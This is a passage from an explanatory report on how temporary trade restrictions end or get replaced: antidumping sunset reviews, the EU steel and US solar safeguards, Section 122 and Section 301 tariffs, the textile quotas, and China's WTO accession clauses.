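| United States | 15.3 years | 16.8 years | 12.0 years |
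| European Union | 7.5 years | 10.5 years | 7.5 years |
| Canada | 8.8 years | 10.7 years | 7.7 years |
| All ten | 10.0 years | 13.4 years | 7.9 years |

Most of the observed averages are shorter because about a third of the duties had not ended yet. A US duty from 2003 that was still in force at the end of 2013 counts as roughly ten years, even if it eventually lasts thirty. By 2013 the United States had extended its duties 1.1 times on average, while a one-in-three chance of removal at each review implies an average of two extensions over a duty's full life. Leaving out the unfinished duties shortens the averages further, because the longest-lived duties are the most likely to be unfinished. The US average then falls to 11.5 years.

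A rough correction is to divide the total time that all duties spent in force by the number that ended. Across the ten economies, 1,844 duties were in force for an average of 7.9 years, or about 14,600 years in total. Of these, 1,248 ended, which gives 11.7 years per ending, longer than the ten years the formula predicts.

The formula's estimate is too low partly because it assumes that every duty was due to expire after five years. Many older US duties had no end date until the WTO rule applied to them. The US duty on Dutch brass sheet ran for more than eleven years before its first review ended it. These old duties raise the observed US average, but duties that had not yet ended lower it by more. The formula's exact match with the EU figure of 7.5 years is therefore partly luck. The EU can also prolong some duties through interim reviews, which the dataset does not include.

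The length of the term also matters. Argentina often imposes duties for two years instead of five, and its duties had the shortest average life of the ten, at 4.8 years. A shorter term allows a duty to expire sooner, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When the next five years begin

Duties also outlast the formula because reviews take time. *How Long are Five Years?*, a 2026 article in the *Global Trade and Customs Journal*, examined all 21 jurisdictions that have imposed more than fifty antidumping duties. Most of them, like the United States, start the new five-year term when the review finishes rather than when the old term ran out, so each renewal adds more than five years.

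The EU's oldest duty on Chinese goods is on tungsten carbide. The EU opened its investigation in December 1988, according to *European Union* (2026), the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list of EU measures against goods from mainland China. A five-year renewal that took effect on 3 June 2017 lasted six years and two months, until the next one took effect on 10 August 2023. The current term runs until August 2028, almost forty years after the investigation began.

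Starting each new five-year term when the review finishes, rather than when the old term ran out, adds more time to a duty the more often it is renewed. Suppose every review takes a year and one duty in three ends at each review. If new terms start when the review finishes, reviews are six years apart and a duty lasts eighteen years on average. If they start when the old term ran out, only the final review adds a year, and the average is sixteen. If one duty in ten ends at each review, the averages are sixty and fifty-one years.

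*How Long are Five Years?* argues that the common practice of starting the next five-year term when a review ends violates the Anti-Dumping Agreement. Article 11.3 lets a duty remain in force "pending" the outcome of a review, which the paper reads as a temporary exception that doesn't move the start of the next term. On this reading, most antidumping duties now in force worldwide violate the agreement. But Article 11.3 also allows five years from "the date of the most recent review", which a government can reasonably take to mean the date the review finished. The legal question is far from settled, but the delay occurs whichever reading is correct.

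### The European Union since 2023

The EU's removal rate has recently been far below the 67% of 1996–2013. According to the European Commission's *42nd Annual Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2024), 23 expiry reviews in 2023 confirmed the duty and two measures expired automatically. In 2024, eleven reviews confirmed the duty and two measures expired. None of the 34 reviews in these two years removed a duty. Counting the automatic expiries, four of 38 duties ended, or about 11%.

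At that rate, T/p gives an expected life of nearly fifty years. Two years of data can't support that forecast, but they make the older 7.5-year average a poor basis for planning.

Part of the change is that European producers now almost always ask for a review. In 2024, the European Commission opened 21 expiry reviews, and only two measures expired automatically. In the earlier data, nearly half of the EU's measures reached their end dates without a review, and most of the measures it removed ended this way.

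The reviews themselves have also become harder for exporters to win. Between 1996 and 2013, about 36% of EU reviews ended the duty, so 34 consecutive renewals are very unlikely to be due to chance. The large share of Chinese cases cannot explain the whole change, because in the earlier period the EU removed duties on Chinese goods at 47% of their end dates, well above the recent rate for all countries.

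Policy has probably played a part. The EU has changed how it calculates normal prices for Chinese goods, and in 2024 the incoming Commission promised to use trade defence more assertively. By the Commission's count, its measures protected more than 625,000 jobs at the end of 2024, up from almost half a million a year earlier. Each newly protected industry may ask for a renewal when its protection is due to expire.

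The pattern seems to have continued in 2025. In July the EU kept its duties on pipe fittings from South Korea, Malaysia and Russia and on coated steel from China, according to VATupdate's *EU imposes new antidumping measures amid trade dispute with the USA* (2025). *Chinese imports fueling rise in EU anti-dumping measures* (Kroet, 2026) reports that the Commission imposed definitive duties in 26 new cases over the year. The number of definitive antidumping measures in force rose by 23 over the same period, from 124 to 147, according to Commission statistics cited by the legal directory Chambers. If each of the 26 cases produced one new antidumping measure, only about three old ones ended. The number could differ slightly, because one case can produce more than one measure and some of the 26 may have concerned subsidies.

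## Safeguards and emergency tariffs with a maximum life

Governments can renew an antidumping duty as often as their reviews allow, but a safeguard has a maximum life. A government can use a safeguard against fairly traded goods when a surge of imports seriously injures its own producers or threatens to, and the measure normally has to cover imports from every country. This is hard on exporters who have done nothing wrong, so it makes sense to limit how long a safeguard can last.

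A fixed limit on how long a measure can last should be much more credible than a sunset review, but the protected industry can still ask for a different measure.

### How the eight-year limit works

The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards lets a government extend a safeguard past its first four years only if it investigates again and finds that the industry still needs the safeguard and is adjusting to competition. A government may impose a provisional safeguard for up to 200 days during the initial investigation, and those days count towards the eight-year maximum.

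If a government expects a safeguard to last more than a year, it must also relax the restriction at regular intervals, and an extended safeguard can't be tighter than it was at the end of the first term. Domestic producers then face a little more foreign competition each year, and the end date should bring only a small further increase. They also have less reason to fight for a tariff that has already fallen by half.

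Safeguards also become more expensive to keep. The government is supposed to offer the affected exporting countries compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If they can't agree, those countries may retaliate with restrictions of similar value, but they must wait three years if the safeguard follows the rules and responds to an absolute rise in imports.

When a safeguard ends, the government generally must wait at least as long as it lasted, and no less than two years, before imposing a new one on the same product. Without this rule, a government could let a safeguard expire and immediately replace it.

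The treaty's drafters also tried to stop governments from using other measures in place of safeguards. Before 1995 governments rarely used formal safeguards. According to an archived WTO page, some preferred "grey area" deals, in which an exporting country agreed to limit its own sales of products such as cars, steel and semiconductors. The Agreement banned these deals and gave governments four years to phase out existing ones. Each importer could keep one deal until the end of 1999, and the European Community kept its deal on Japanese cars.

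That closed the route that governments had been using, but other WTO rules still left several open.

### The EU steel safeguard and its successor

The EU introduced a provisional safeguard on steel in July 2018 and a definitive one the following January. The safeguard used tariff quotas, which let in a set quantity of each product free of duty and put a 25% duty on anything above that. In July 2024 the European Commission extended the safeguard to the eight-year maximum. Later that year several member states asked for another review because the steel industry's position had worsened, and from April 2025 the Commission changed how it managed the quotas. The Commission could not extend the safeguard again, and it expired on 30 June 2026.

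The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384* (2026) applied from the next day. The table compares the two measures, using the regulation and the European Commission's *New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries* (2026). The old quota is calculated from the Commission's statement that the new one is about 47% smaller.

| | Safeguard, to 30 June 2026 | Regulation, from 1 July 2026 |
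|---|---:|---:|
| Duty-free quota per year | about 34.6 million tonnes | 18.3 million tonnes |
| Duty above the quota | 25% | 50% |
| Product categories | 28 | 30 |
| Maximum life | 8 years | none |

The EU calculated the new quota by applying imports' 2013 share of its steel market, about 13%, to 2024 consumption. The Commission can adjust the total, but only between 14.4 and 22.2 million tonnes. Even the top of that range is more than a third below the old quota, so exporters can't get their previous access back without new legislation.

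The Agreement on Safeguards would not have allowed any of this. An extended safeguard can't become tighter, and the EU could not have imposed a new one on the same steel until the middle of 2034. The Commission's page calls the regulation a "new safeguard measure", which is understandable as everyday language, but the regulation would have a serious legal problem if it were a safeguard under the Agreement.

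The new regulation has a different legal basis from the old safeguard, which the Commission adopted by implementing regulation. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU passed the new law under Article 207(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which gives them a general power to legislate on trade. At the WTO, the EU has been negotiating under Article XXVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which lets a member change the tariff limits it has promised to respect, normally in exchange for compensation. The eight-year limit doesn't apply to that procedure.

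The regulation has a review clause but no sunset clause. By 30 June 2029, and every three years after that, the Commission must evaluate how well the regulation works and whether the circumstances that justified it persist. It may then propose an amendment. If it doesn't, the quotas and the 50% duty stay in force unless a new law ends them. By contrast, inaction under the safeguard led to free trade in steel, apart from other duties.

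The regulation does limit the Commission's power to adjust the quotas to five years, but the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Is it really the same restriction?

In *EU Steel Tariff Wall Doubles to 50%* (2026), analysts at Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting company, argue that the regulation is more than a continuation of the old safeguard because its aim is different. They say the safeguard was meant to stop steel shut out of other markets from being diverted to Europe, while the new system is meant to defend against excess capacity and high-carbon steel.

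The new measure is a tighter replacement for the safeguard, although its aim has changed somewhat. A foreign steel mill cares about how much it can sell, and on 1 July it could sell much less duty-free than the day before. The EU's legislators also wrote in the preamble that they needed a measure "replacing" the safeguard.

Their reasons were mostly about overcapacity. They expected the world's surplus steelmaking capacity to grow from 602 million tonnes in 2024 to 721 million in 2027, and worried that tariffs elsewhere would divert more steel to Europe. The European industry had lost more than 30 million tonnes of capacity and around 30,000 jobs since 2018, and in 2024 it used only 67% of its remaining capacity. They also cited steel's importance for defence.

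Those losses happened while the safeguard was in force. Under the Agreement, a safeguard is meant to give an industry time to adjust, but after eight years the EU was describing its steel industry as being in a "dire situation". The figures don't show whether the safeguard was too weak or whether protection couldn't solve the problem at all. They do suggest why the legislators, who regarded overcapacity as a structural problem "unlikely to be resolved in the short or medium-term", left out an end date.

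Five Japanese steel industry groups called the measure "inappropriate and regrettable" and said it was unfair to Japan, given the country's economic ties with the EU, according to Argus Media's *Japan steel groups slam new EU safeguard measure* (2026).

The Commission had tried to soften the effect on countries like Japan that have trade agreements with the EU. EUbusiness' *New rules to protect EU steel industry come into force* (2026) reports that the Commission reserved half of the quota for these countries and opened the other half to everyone, and that many trading partners had provisionally accepted their quotas.

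Reserving half the quota for countries with trade agreements offsets only part of their loss. These countries supply 80% of the EU's steel imports. If they used 80% of the old quota and now get all of the reserved half of the new one plus 80% of the open half, their duty-free access still falls by about 40%, while everyone else's falls by almost three quarters. This is only a rough guide because real quotas vary by product and country, but it shows why a partner might accept its share and still resent the measure.

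### The US safeguard on solar cells

The United States imposes safeguards under Section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974, and US law has the same eight-year limit. USITC's *Crystalline Silicon Photovoltaic Cells* (2026) gives the official history of the solar case. The safeguard took effect on 7 February 2018 for four years, with a tariff quota on solar cells and extra duties on finished panels. In 2021 two groups of producers asked for an extension. The Commission found that the industry still needed protection and was adjusting, and the president extended the safeguard for four more years. It ended on 6 February 2026.

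The duty started at 30% and had fallen to 14% by the final year, according to Patel in *The Section 201 solar tariff just died*. Importers therefore gained much less from its expiry than they would have at the original rate.

US law requires the Commission to evaluate a safeguard after it ends. USITC (2026) announced the solar report in August, six months after the last duty ended and too late to influence the extension. The Commission had asked US producers whether they could compete without the safeguard, but it withheld their answers from the published report as confidential.

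Whether the safeguard lapsed or was replaced is harder to decide than in the steel case. Patel argues that four overlapping tariff programmes replaced it, with combined rates above 300% in some cases. That overstates the connection, because some of these duties were already in force before the safeguard ended, so they could reduce the effect of its ending but not replace it. The USITC questionnaire asked producers to separate the effects of the safeguard from those of antidumping and countervailing duties, which would make little sense if the two had not overlapped.

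Newer cases look more like a replacement. US imports of solar cells and panels from Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam fell from 49 gigawatts in 2024 to 16 in 2025, while imports from Indonesia and Laos rose from 4 to 30. PolicyRisk's *Solar Tariffs Get Report Card* lists the antidumping and countervailing duty investigations into solar cells from India, Indonesia and Laos, whose final phase the Commission scheduled in 2026. These three countries supplied about 60% of US solar imports in 2025.

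These investigations concern dumping and subsidies, so they could have gone ahead with or without the safeguard. The safeguard lapsed, but much of the protection probably moved to duties on particular countries. Solar companies in countries without such duties benefited from the lapse. A company in Indonesia may face a larger duty in place of the 14% one, and the new duty will have a five-year sunset review but no maximum life.

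### The 150-day surcharge

Section 122 of the same Trade Act has the shortest fixed term in US tariff law. It lets the president impose tariffs of up to 15% for at most 150 days to deal with a balance-of-payments crisis. Only an Act of Congress can extend them, according to White & Case's *Trump Administration Imposes 10% Section 122 Tariff* (2026).

President Trump turned to this power after the Supreme Court ruled on 20 February 2026 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act doesn't authorise tariffs. He had used that Act in 2025 to put tariffs on most of the world. On the day of the ruling, he signed the proclamation published in the Federal Register as *Imposing a Temporary Import Surcharge To Address Fundamental International Payments Problems* (2026). The new 10% surcharge began on 24 February, just as customs officers stopped collecting the old tariffs. Its 150 days ran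 out at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July.

It ended on time, and Congress did not extend it. But at 12:01 a.m. on 24 July, new tariffs of 10% to 12.5% took effect on imports from 60 economies. Those economies account for about 99.4% of US imports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs* (2026), although the tariffs have many exclusions for particular products and countries.

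The new tariffs rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers foreign practices that the United States considers unreasonable or discriminatory. The practice in this case was failing to ban imports made with forced labour. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) defended its process by citing two rounds of public hearings and more than 2,100 comments. Some officials may well care about forced labour, even if the government also had another motive.

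But the timing leaves little doubt about the other motive. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration announced that it would quickly find other legal tools for tariffs, and by 13 March it had opened the 60 investigations, as EY (2026) reported. The surcharge was then less than three weeks old. Its successor later replaced it without a gap, at nearly the same rate and on nearly all of the same trade. Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) described the switch as an extension, which it was for most importers.

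Revenue also mattered, as import taxes had gone from a peak of $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion a month by March, according to Wiseman (2026), in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall*. Wiseman thought Congress was unlikely to extend the surcharge, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the midterm elections were approaching. The 150-day limit therefore stopped the president from using Section 122 any longer. It also spared members of Congress a vote on a tariff that many of them would have found awkward to defend.

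China, Japan and other trading partners objected to the new tariffs, and Australia's trade minister called them "completely unjustified", according to AP's *US tariff hikes linked to claims of foreign forced labor* (2026). Their annoyance was understandable, but the tariffs should have come as little surprise. A week before the deadline, trade lawyers and analysts told Wiseman they were confident the administration would get replacement tariffs in place. They knew that Section 122 would expire, but their clients cared about whether imports would still face a tariff, so they advised them with that in mind.

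### Section 301 and the tariffs on China

Section 301 tariffs also have a sunset clause, but it is weak. Under Section 307 of the Trade Act, the tariffs end after four years unless, in the last 60 days, the original petitioner or a US industry that benefits from them asks in writing for them to continue. A request leads to a review of how well the tariffs have worked and what they cost the US economy. The law doesn't specify any finding that would require the government to end them.

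The best-known test is the set of tariffs that the first Trump administration put on Chinese goods in 2018, which were due to start expiring in July 2022. US industries asked for them to continue, so USTR kept them in force and began a review. The review finished in May 2024, almost two years after the first expiry date. The Biden administration then kept the tariffs and raised the rates on several products, including electric cars and semiconductors.

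As with antidumping duties, one letter from a US producer can be enough to stop the tariffs on China from expiring automatically. But an antidumping duty covers one product, while these tariffs covered thousands, so at least one of the protected industries was almost certain to send a letter.

The same clause should apply to the 2026 tariffs on 60 economies, which would put their end date in July 2030. Those tariffs protect an even wider range of industries, so the clause alone is very unlikely to end them. A later president, a court, or a trade deal with one of the countries concerned might do so.

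### Safeguards that ended quietly

Some safeguards end without being replaced. The US safeguard on large home washing machines began on the same day as the one on solar cells. The president extended it once, and it expired in February 2023, after five years. No new measure took its place at the time, although an older antidumping duty on Chinese washers remained. More than two years later, in June 2025, the United States applied its steel tariffs to the steel in imported washing machines, but the gap was too long and the policy too general for this to count as a replacement.

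In January 2019 the EU put safeguards on Indica rice from Cambodia and Myanmar, which otherwise qualified for lower tariffs under a scheme for developing countries. The safeguards expired in January 2022. According to the European Commission, the EU re-imposed them in March 2024 to comply with a court judgment, but only for the three years that had already passed. The case shows that the EU can let a restriction expire, but it is weak evidence about the eight-year limit because the safeguard belonged to the EU's preference scheme and not to the general WTO system.

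Five cases are too few to estimate a removal rate, and they are not a random sample. A replacement as large as the steel regulation gets more attention than the expiry of a rice duty. A fair estimate would cover every safeguard that governments have notified to the WTO and track what happened to each product in the years after the end date. It would probably find a larger share of true lapses than the famous cases suggest.

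The famous cases may still be the better guide for a measure that a government considers strategically important. Replacing a capped measure takes a lot of work. The EU had to pass a law through Parliament and the Council and negotiate with its trading partners, and the United States had to investigate 60 economies in under five months. Governments did that work for steel and for a tariff on almost all imports, but not for washing machines or rice.

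## Time-limited discrimination in textile quotas and China's WTO entry terms

Safeguards normally apply to imports from every country, while a compute tier restricts particular countries. Its closest precedents in trade law are the textile quotas that ended in 2005 and the terms on which China joined the WTO in December 2001. Both let importing countries treat named exporters worse than others for a fixed period, and the exporters had accepted this by treaty.

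### Forty years of temporary quotas

The quotas began as temporary relief for textile industries in rich countries. *China's Experience under the Multi-Fiber Arrangement (MFA) and the Agreement on Textiles* (Brambilla, Khandelwal and Schott, 2010) traces them to 1955, when the United States got Japan to limit its textile exports. Governments signed a one-year agreement on cotton textiles in 1961 and a longer one in 1962, which they kept renewing. In 1974 they replaced it with the Multi Fibre Arrangement (MFA), which also covered wool and synthetic fibres. They meant the MFA to be temporary too but extended it several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Textile and Apparel Quota Phaseout*. It lasted until the end of 1994.

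Importing countries set a separate limit for each exporting country, so a Chinese shirt could be subject to a quota when an identical shirt from elsewhere was not. Rogmann and Stadtler report in *Is Free Trade with China in Peril?* that the right to export sometimes cost as much as 50% of a garment's price.

Buyers responded by moving orders to countries with unused quotas or no quotas. *Assuring Development Gains from the International Trading System and Trade Negotiations* (2004), by the UN trade and development body UNCTAD, reports that Bangladesh's clothing exports rose from $1 million in 1978 to $4.5 billion in 2001. Some poor countries therefore came to depend on a system designed to restrict their exports, because it restricted China's more.

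### The ten-year phase-out

The WTO's *Agreement on Textiles and Clothing* (ATC, 1994) took over the remaining quotas in January 1995. Article 9 terminated the agreement and every restriction under it on 1 January 2005, and ruled out renewal: "There shall be no extension of this Agreement." A WTO guide later described the ATC as the only WTO agreement with "self-destruction built in".

Importing countries had to bring textiles under normal trade rules in four stages, each set as a share of their 1990 import volume. The first three stages, in 1995, 1998 and 2002, covered 16%, 17% and 18%, which left 49% for the fourth stage, on the final day.

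In practice, importing countries left even more than that until the last stage, about 80% of their restricted goods by UNCTAD's estimate. They chose which products to free at each stage, and they could count products that had never been under quota. In 1990 the United States imported 17.1 billion square metres of textiles covered by the agreement, but only 12.2 billion were subject to quotas. The other 4.9 billion could have met nearly nine tenths of its obligations in the first two stages. In the first stage, for example, the United States freed tents and life jackets, though neither had a quota.

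The agreement also made the remaining quotas grow faster over time. A quota that had been growing by 6% a year in 1994 would grow by about 7%, then 8.7% and finally 11%, so by 2004 it would be 2.3 times its original size. This should have made the final removal of quotas less abrupt, but China got none of the extra growth until it joined the WTO. The United States then lifted its quotas on Chinese goods from the first three stages all at once, in January 2002. Chinese exports of the third-stage goods roughly quadrupled, which gave three years' warning of what would happen in 2005.

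In March 2004, textile industry associations from the United States, Turkey and Mexico tried to postpone the deadline, calling for the quotas to continue until the end of 2007. Mauritius, supported by Bangladesh and Nepal, asked for an emergency WTO meeting about the harm that ending the quotas could do to vulnerable economies. But extending the agreement would have required the consent of countries that expected to gain from its end. According to *Safeguards on Textile and Apparel Imports from China* (Jones, 2006), China, India and Brazil blocked even a proposal for a WTO work programme on how to adjust.

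Importing governments also had reasons to keep the end date. Developing countries had accepted the ten-year wait as part of the wider bargain that created the WTO, and UNCTAD warned that changing it could reopen the rest of that bargain. Retailers wanted cheaper clothes and lobbied against an extension, and the quotas ended on time.

### What China agreed to

China's entry terms contained three clauses that allowed other WTO members to single out Chinese goods for a limited time.

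| Clause | What it allowed | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Textile safeguard (paragraph 242 of the working party report) | Limits on the growth of Chinese textile imports | 31 December 2008 |
| Product-specific safeguard (section 16 of the accession protocol) | Restrictions on any Chinese product whose imports were disrupting a market | 11 December 2013 |
| Antidumping price rule (section 15(a)(ii) of the protocol) | Disregarding Chinese prices and costs when calculating dumping | 11 December 2016 |

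In return, China got quota-free access for its textiles and the other benefits of WTO membership. It presumably thought these benefits outweighed the temporary discrimination, which looked limited because it had end dates.

### New limits on Chinese textiles

Chinese exports to the United States of the textile and clothing products whose quotas ended in January 2005 rose by about 270% that year, according to Brambilla and colleagues. Almost every other country's exports of those products to the United States fell.

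The textile safeguard was easy for importing countries to use. A WTO member that believed Chinese textiles were disrupting its market could request consultations with China. As soon as China received the request, it had to keep its shipments to that member no more than 7.5% above the previous year's level, or 6% for wool. Each limit lasted up to a year, unless the member applied again or the two sides agreed otherwise.

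In December 2004, weeks before the quotas ended, the EU adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 2200/2004*, which set up advance monitoring of Chinese textiles and noted that China's entry terms allowed special rules to continue. On 10 June 2005 China agreed to limit the growth of its exports to the EU to between 8% and 12.5% a year until the end of 2007 in ten categories, only five of which the EU had investigated. That summer, more than 80 million garments that European importers had already paid for were stranded in ports.

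The United States put limits on several Chinese products and then signed a broader deal with China in November 2005. The deal covered 34 products, compared with 19 under the existing safeguards, according to USTR's *Benefits from Establishing Quotas on Certain Chinese Apparel Exports* (2005). It was to end on 31 December 2008, when the safeguard was also due to expire.

The old quotas had lapsed for India and other WTO members, but new, much looser limits replaced them for China on some of the most important products. The United States had allowed in 2.4 million dozen pairs of Chinese cotton trousers in 2004. The new deal set the 2006 limit at 19.7 million dozen, about eight times as many. It slowed further growth but let China keep most of what it had gained in 2005.

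The new limits also ended on schedule. The EU replaced its limits with a year of joint monitoring of eight categories, which tracked shipments without restricting them. From January 2009 Chinese textiles could enter the EU without an import licence, according to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Commercial Information Circular No. 625/2008* (2008). The US limits expired at the end of 2008, although Lu reports in *The Outlook for U.S* that the US industry had asked the government to start monitoring Chinese imports instead.

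Quotas did not return. The United States put extra tariffs on Chinese fabrics in 2018 and on most Chinese clothing in 2019, under Section 301. These tariffs came about ten years after the textile limits ended and were part of tariffs on most Chinese goods, so they did not replace the limits.

Many buyers had not expected the limits to end. In Apparel News' *2009 Might Not Be the End for Apparel Quotas*, a senior manager at Liz Claiborne, then a $4.85 billion clothing company, said he was planning as if they would last well beyond 2009, and a customs lawyer called quotas "a hard habit to break". The quotas did end on the treaty date, but that date had not reassured many of the firms it was supposed to. Their doubts were reasonable because governments had been renewing or replacing temporary textile limits since the 1960s, the end of the quotas in 2005 had brought new ones within months, and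 the product-specific safeguard would still be available until 2013.

### The product-specific safeguard

Section 16 of the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001) let a member restrict a Chinese product if rapidly rising imports were a significant cause of "material injury" to its own producers. An ordinary safeguard requires serious injury, which is harder to show. The clause was to end 12 years after accession.

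The best-known use was in September 2009, when President Obama put extra duties on Chinese tyres for three years, starting at 35%. China challenged them at the WTO and lost. *US–Tyres*, an academic study of the case, points out that this was the first dispute in which a government successfully used an accession protocol as a defence. The WTO's courts therefore upheld the discrimination during its term, and China could have asked them to stop it if it had continued after the term ended.

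The tyre duties expired in 2012 and the safeguard clause in December 2013, and no government claimed that it could still use the clause. But in 2015 the United States imposed antidumping and countervailing duties on Chinese car tyres. These covered the same product from the same country, but came nearly three years after the earlier duties expired, so the case falls somewhere between a lapse and a replacement.

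Importing countries could give up the clause more easily because they could still restrict Chinese goods with ordinary safeguards and antidumping duties. The duties were especially easy to impose as long as importing countries could disregard Chinese prices.

### What section 15 says

To calculate dumping, a government compares the price of an exported product with its "normal value", which is usually its price in the exporting country. Suppose a Chinese company sells a chair for $80 both at home and abroad. The chair isn't being dumped if the government uses Chinese prices. But if the government decides that those prices are unreliable, it can estimate what the chair would cost to make and sell in another country. If that comes to $120, the chair has been dumped by $40, and the duty can be 50%.

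Section 15(a) of China's protocol lets the importing country use either Chinese prices or costs, or a method "not based on a strict comparison with domestic prices or costs in China". Subparagraph (i) requires Chinese prices if the Chinese producers clearly show that market conditions prevail in their industry, and subparagraph (ii) allows the other method if they can't.

Section 15(d) provides that subparagraph (a)(ii) "shall expire 15 years after the date of accession", that is, on 11 December 2016. It leaves the introduction to section 15(a) and subparagraph (a)(i) in place. The section doesn't specify what an importing country should do after that date if Chinese producers still can't show that market conditions prevail.

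China argued that the special treatment ended when subparagraph (ii) expired, because no other provision allowed governments to disregard Chinese prices in these circumstances. Without it, they had to follow the normal rules. *China's WTO Complaint Against U.S. NME Treatment* (2016) quotes the Chinese government's argument that the expired text no longer gave them "a legal basis" for disregarding those prices. China also argued that governments couldn't rely on an old GATT note about non-market economies. That note concerns countries where the state has a complete or nearly complete monopoly of trade and fixes all domestic prices, which hardly describes modern China.

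The negotiating history gives China's reading some support. When the Clinton administration presented its 1999 deal with China to the US public, it said the provision on antidumping methods would stay in force for 15 years after accession. In a 2011 dispute over steel fasteners, the Appellate Body also remarked that section 15(a) would expire in 2016. That remark wasn't necessary to decide the case, so its legal weight is uncertain.

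The United States argued in USTR's *U.S. Third Party Executive Summary* (2018) that the right to reject Chinese prices had always come from Article VI of the GATT, which requires prices to be comparable, and that non-market prices are not comparable. On this view, section 15 only clarified how that right applied to China, so the expiry of one part of section 15 could not remove it.

This argument has a serious weakness, because it is hard to see why governments negotiated permission to reject Chinese prices for 15 years if they could already do so. The US and EU answered that the expiry changed the burden of proof. Until 2016, Chinese producers had to show that market conditions prevailed. After that, in their view, producers no longer had to show this, but an importing government could still reject Chinese prices if it had evidence that they did not reflect a market.

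The text gives that reading some support. Another sentence in section 15(d) ends all of section 15(a) once China establishes that it is a market economy under the importing country's law. The drafters could have used the same words for the 15-year date, but they ended only subparagraph (ii). *Interpreting Paragraph 15 of China's Protocol of Accession*, a journal article, also argues that the text doesn't promise China automatic market economy status in 2016.

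China didn't need recognition as a market economy to win, however, because it could argue that the normal rules applied regardless. Its reading gives the 15-year date a clear purpose, while the US and EU reading makes better sense of the words that did not expire.

### What changed in practice

In an October 2017 review, the US Department of Commerce concluded that China was still a non-market economy, and it continued to use costs from other countries to calculate duties on Chinese goods. Under US law, that status lasts until Commerce revokes it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the burden of proof had moved to the importing government, though Commerce could reply that its 2017 review had met that burden.

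Under its old rules, the EU compared Chinese export prices with prices in a third country unless the Chinese producer showed that it operated under market conditions. Regulation (EU) 2017/2321, which took effect in December 2017, removed the distinction between market and non-market economies for all WTO members. The European Commission can now disregard domestic prices and costs in any exporting country if it finds "significant distortions", meaning that substantial government intervention affects them. Evidence can include state ownership, public policies that favour domestic suppliers, and cheap credit from state banks. The Commission then calculates a normal value from costs in a comparable country or from international prices.

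The EU can fairly say that this method treats all countries alike and that the Commission has to find the distortions itself. The method is also more demanding than a simple presumption against China. But the Commission published a long report on distortions in China on the day the new rules took effect, and it can reuse that report in later cases. A Chinese exporter can try to show that particular costs were not distorted, much as it had to do before 2016.

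The new method also faces a legal risk. In October 2016, in a case about Argentine biodiesel, the Appellate Body ruled that the EU could not reject producers' recorded costs merely because a government policy had made their raw materials cheap. The EU says its new rules comply with WTO law, but no panel has ruled on how they apply to Chinese goods.

The restriction continued after the price rule expired. The United States kept the same method but justified it with a different legal argument, while the EU replaced its method with another that can have much the same effect. Neither change gave Chinese exporters what China thought they had been promised.

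### The case that China dropped

China started WTO cases against the United States and the EU on 12 December 2016, the day after subparagraph (ii) expired. It pursued only the EU case, DS516, which concerned the old method. The United States took part as a third party, and its trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, called the case the "most serious litigation matter" at the WTO (Gao and Zhou 2019, *The End of the WTO and the Last Case?*).

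The panel gave the two sides a confidential interim report in March 2019. Politico saw the document, and its *China's Losing Fight at the WTO* (2019) reported that the ruling was going against China. In May China asked the panel to suspend its work, and the panel did so on 14 June. Under WTO rules, the panel's authority would lapse if China didn't revive the case within a year. China let it lapse in June 2020, according to CCAS's *China-WTO*, a summary from an Indian research centre.

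China probably suspended its WTO case mainly to keep the panel's reasoning from becoming public. An official close to the case told Miles (2019), in *China Pulls WTO Suit over Claim to Be a Market Economy*, that China had lost so badly that it didn't want anyone to see the reasoning, and the suspension came shortly after an unfavourable interim report. Reducing tensions at a difficult time for world trade may also have been part of the reason, as Chinese experts said in Global Times' *China suspends WTO case to ease trade friction* (2019).

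China's decision prevented an official ruling against it, so China can still maintain its interpretation. The decision also left the EU and the United States free to continue. Neither side could have got a final ruling from the Appellate Body after December 2019 anyway, because it had stopped functioning.

### Why some end dates held

Neither a ban on renewal nor access to the WTO's dispute system explains the difference between these cases. None of the end dates could be extended under its own terms, and the dispute system was available for all of them. A court can only enforce what a treaty says, and the panel in DS516 apparently thought that section 15 required less than China believed.

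The textile agreement was better worded than Section 15(d). It terminated the restrictions themselves and stated that full integration into normal trade rules would follow. Anyone could check whether a quota still existed in January 2005. Section 15(d) ended a permission, which the importing countries could argue they had never needed. An antidumping method is also harder to observe than a quota, because a government can change its legal justification and still calculate similar duties.

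Less was also at stake in the textile quotas than in the antidumping method. Textiles and clothing were declining industries in the rich countries, and large retailers wanted the quotas gone. The 2008 deadline arrived during a global recession. Reuters' *China warns against textile quotas as exports struggle* (2009) reported dim prospects for Chinese textile exports, so textile producers in the rich countries had a weaker case for more protection than in 2005. The antidumping method mattered to any industry that competed with China. Giving it up would have made it harder to impose new duties and justify high rates, just as complaints about Chinese steel peaked.

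Reciprocal gains are more useful for enforcing an end date when each side still has something to withhold. In 2004, a broken promise on textiles could have damaged the wider WTO bargain and the ongoing trade talks. China had much less leverage in 2016 because it had already cut its tariffs and opened its markets as a condition of joining. It could reverse those steps only by breaking its own commitments or by winning the right to retaliate through a WTO case.

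Clearer wording might have protected China, but it might also have prevented a deal. If the text had required every member to use Chinese prices from December 2016, the US and European governments would have had to defend that promise to their steelmakers in 1999. With the vaguer text, China could expect equal treatment in 15 years, while importing countries could put off deciding whether to grant it.

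## European Union and United Nations sanctions with expiry dates

Sanctions are restrictions, such as asset freezes, travel bans and trade embargoes, that governments impose to change the behaviour of a state, company or person. Many have an end date. Any of the 27 European Union member states can block the renewal of EU sanctions, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block the renewal of UN sanctions.

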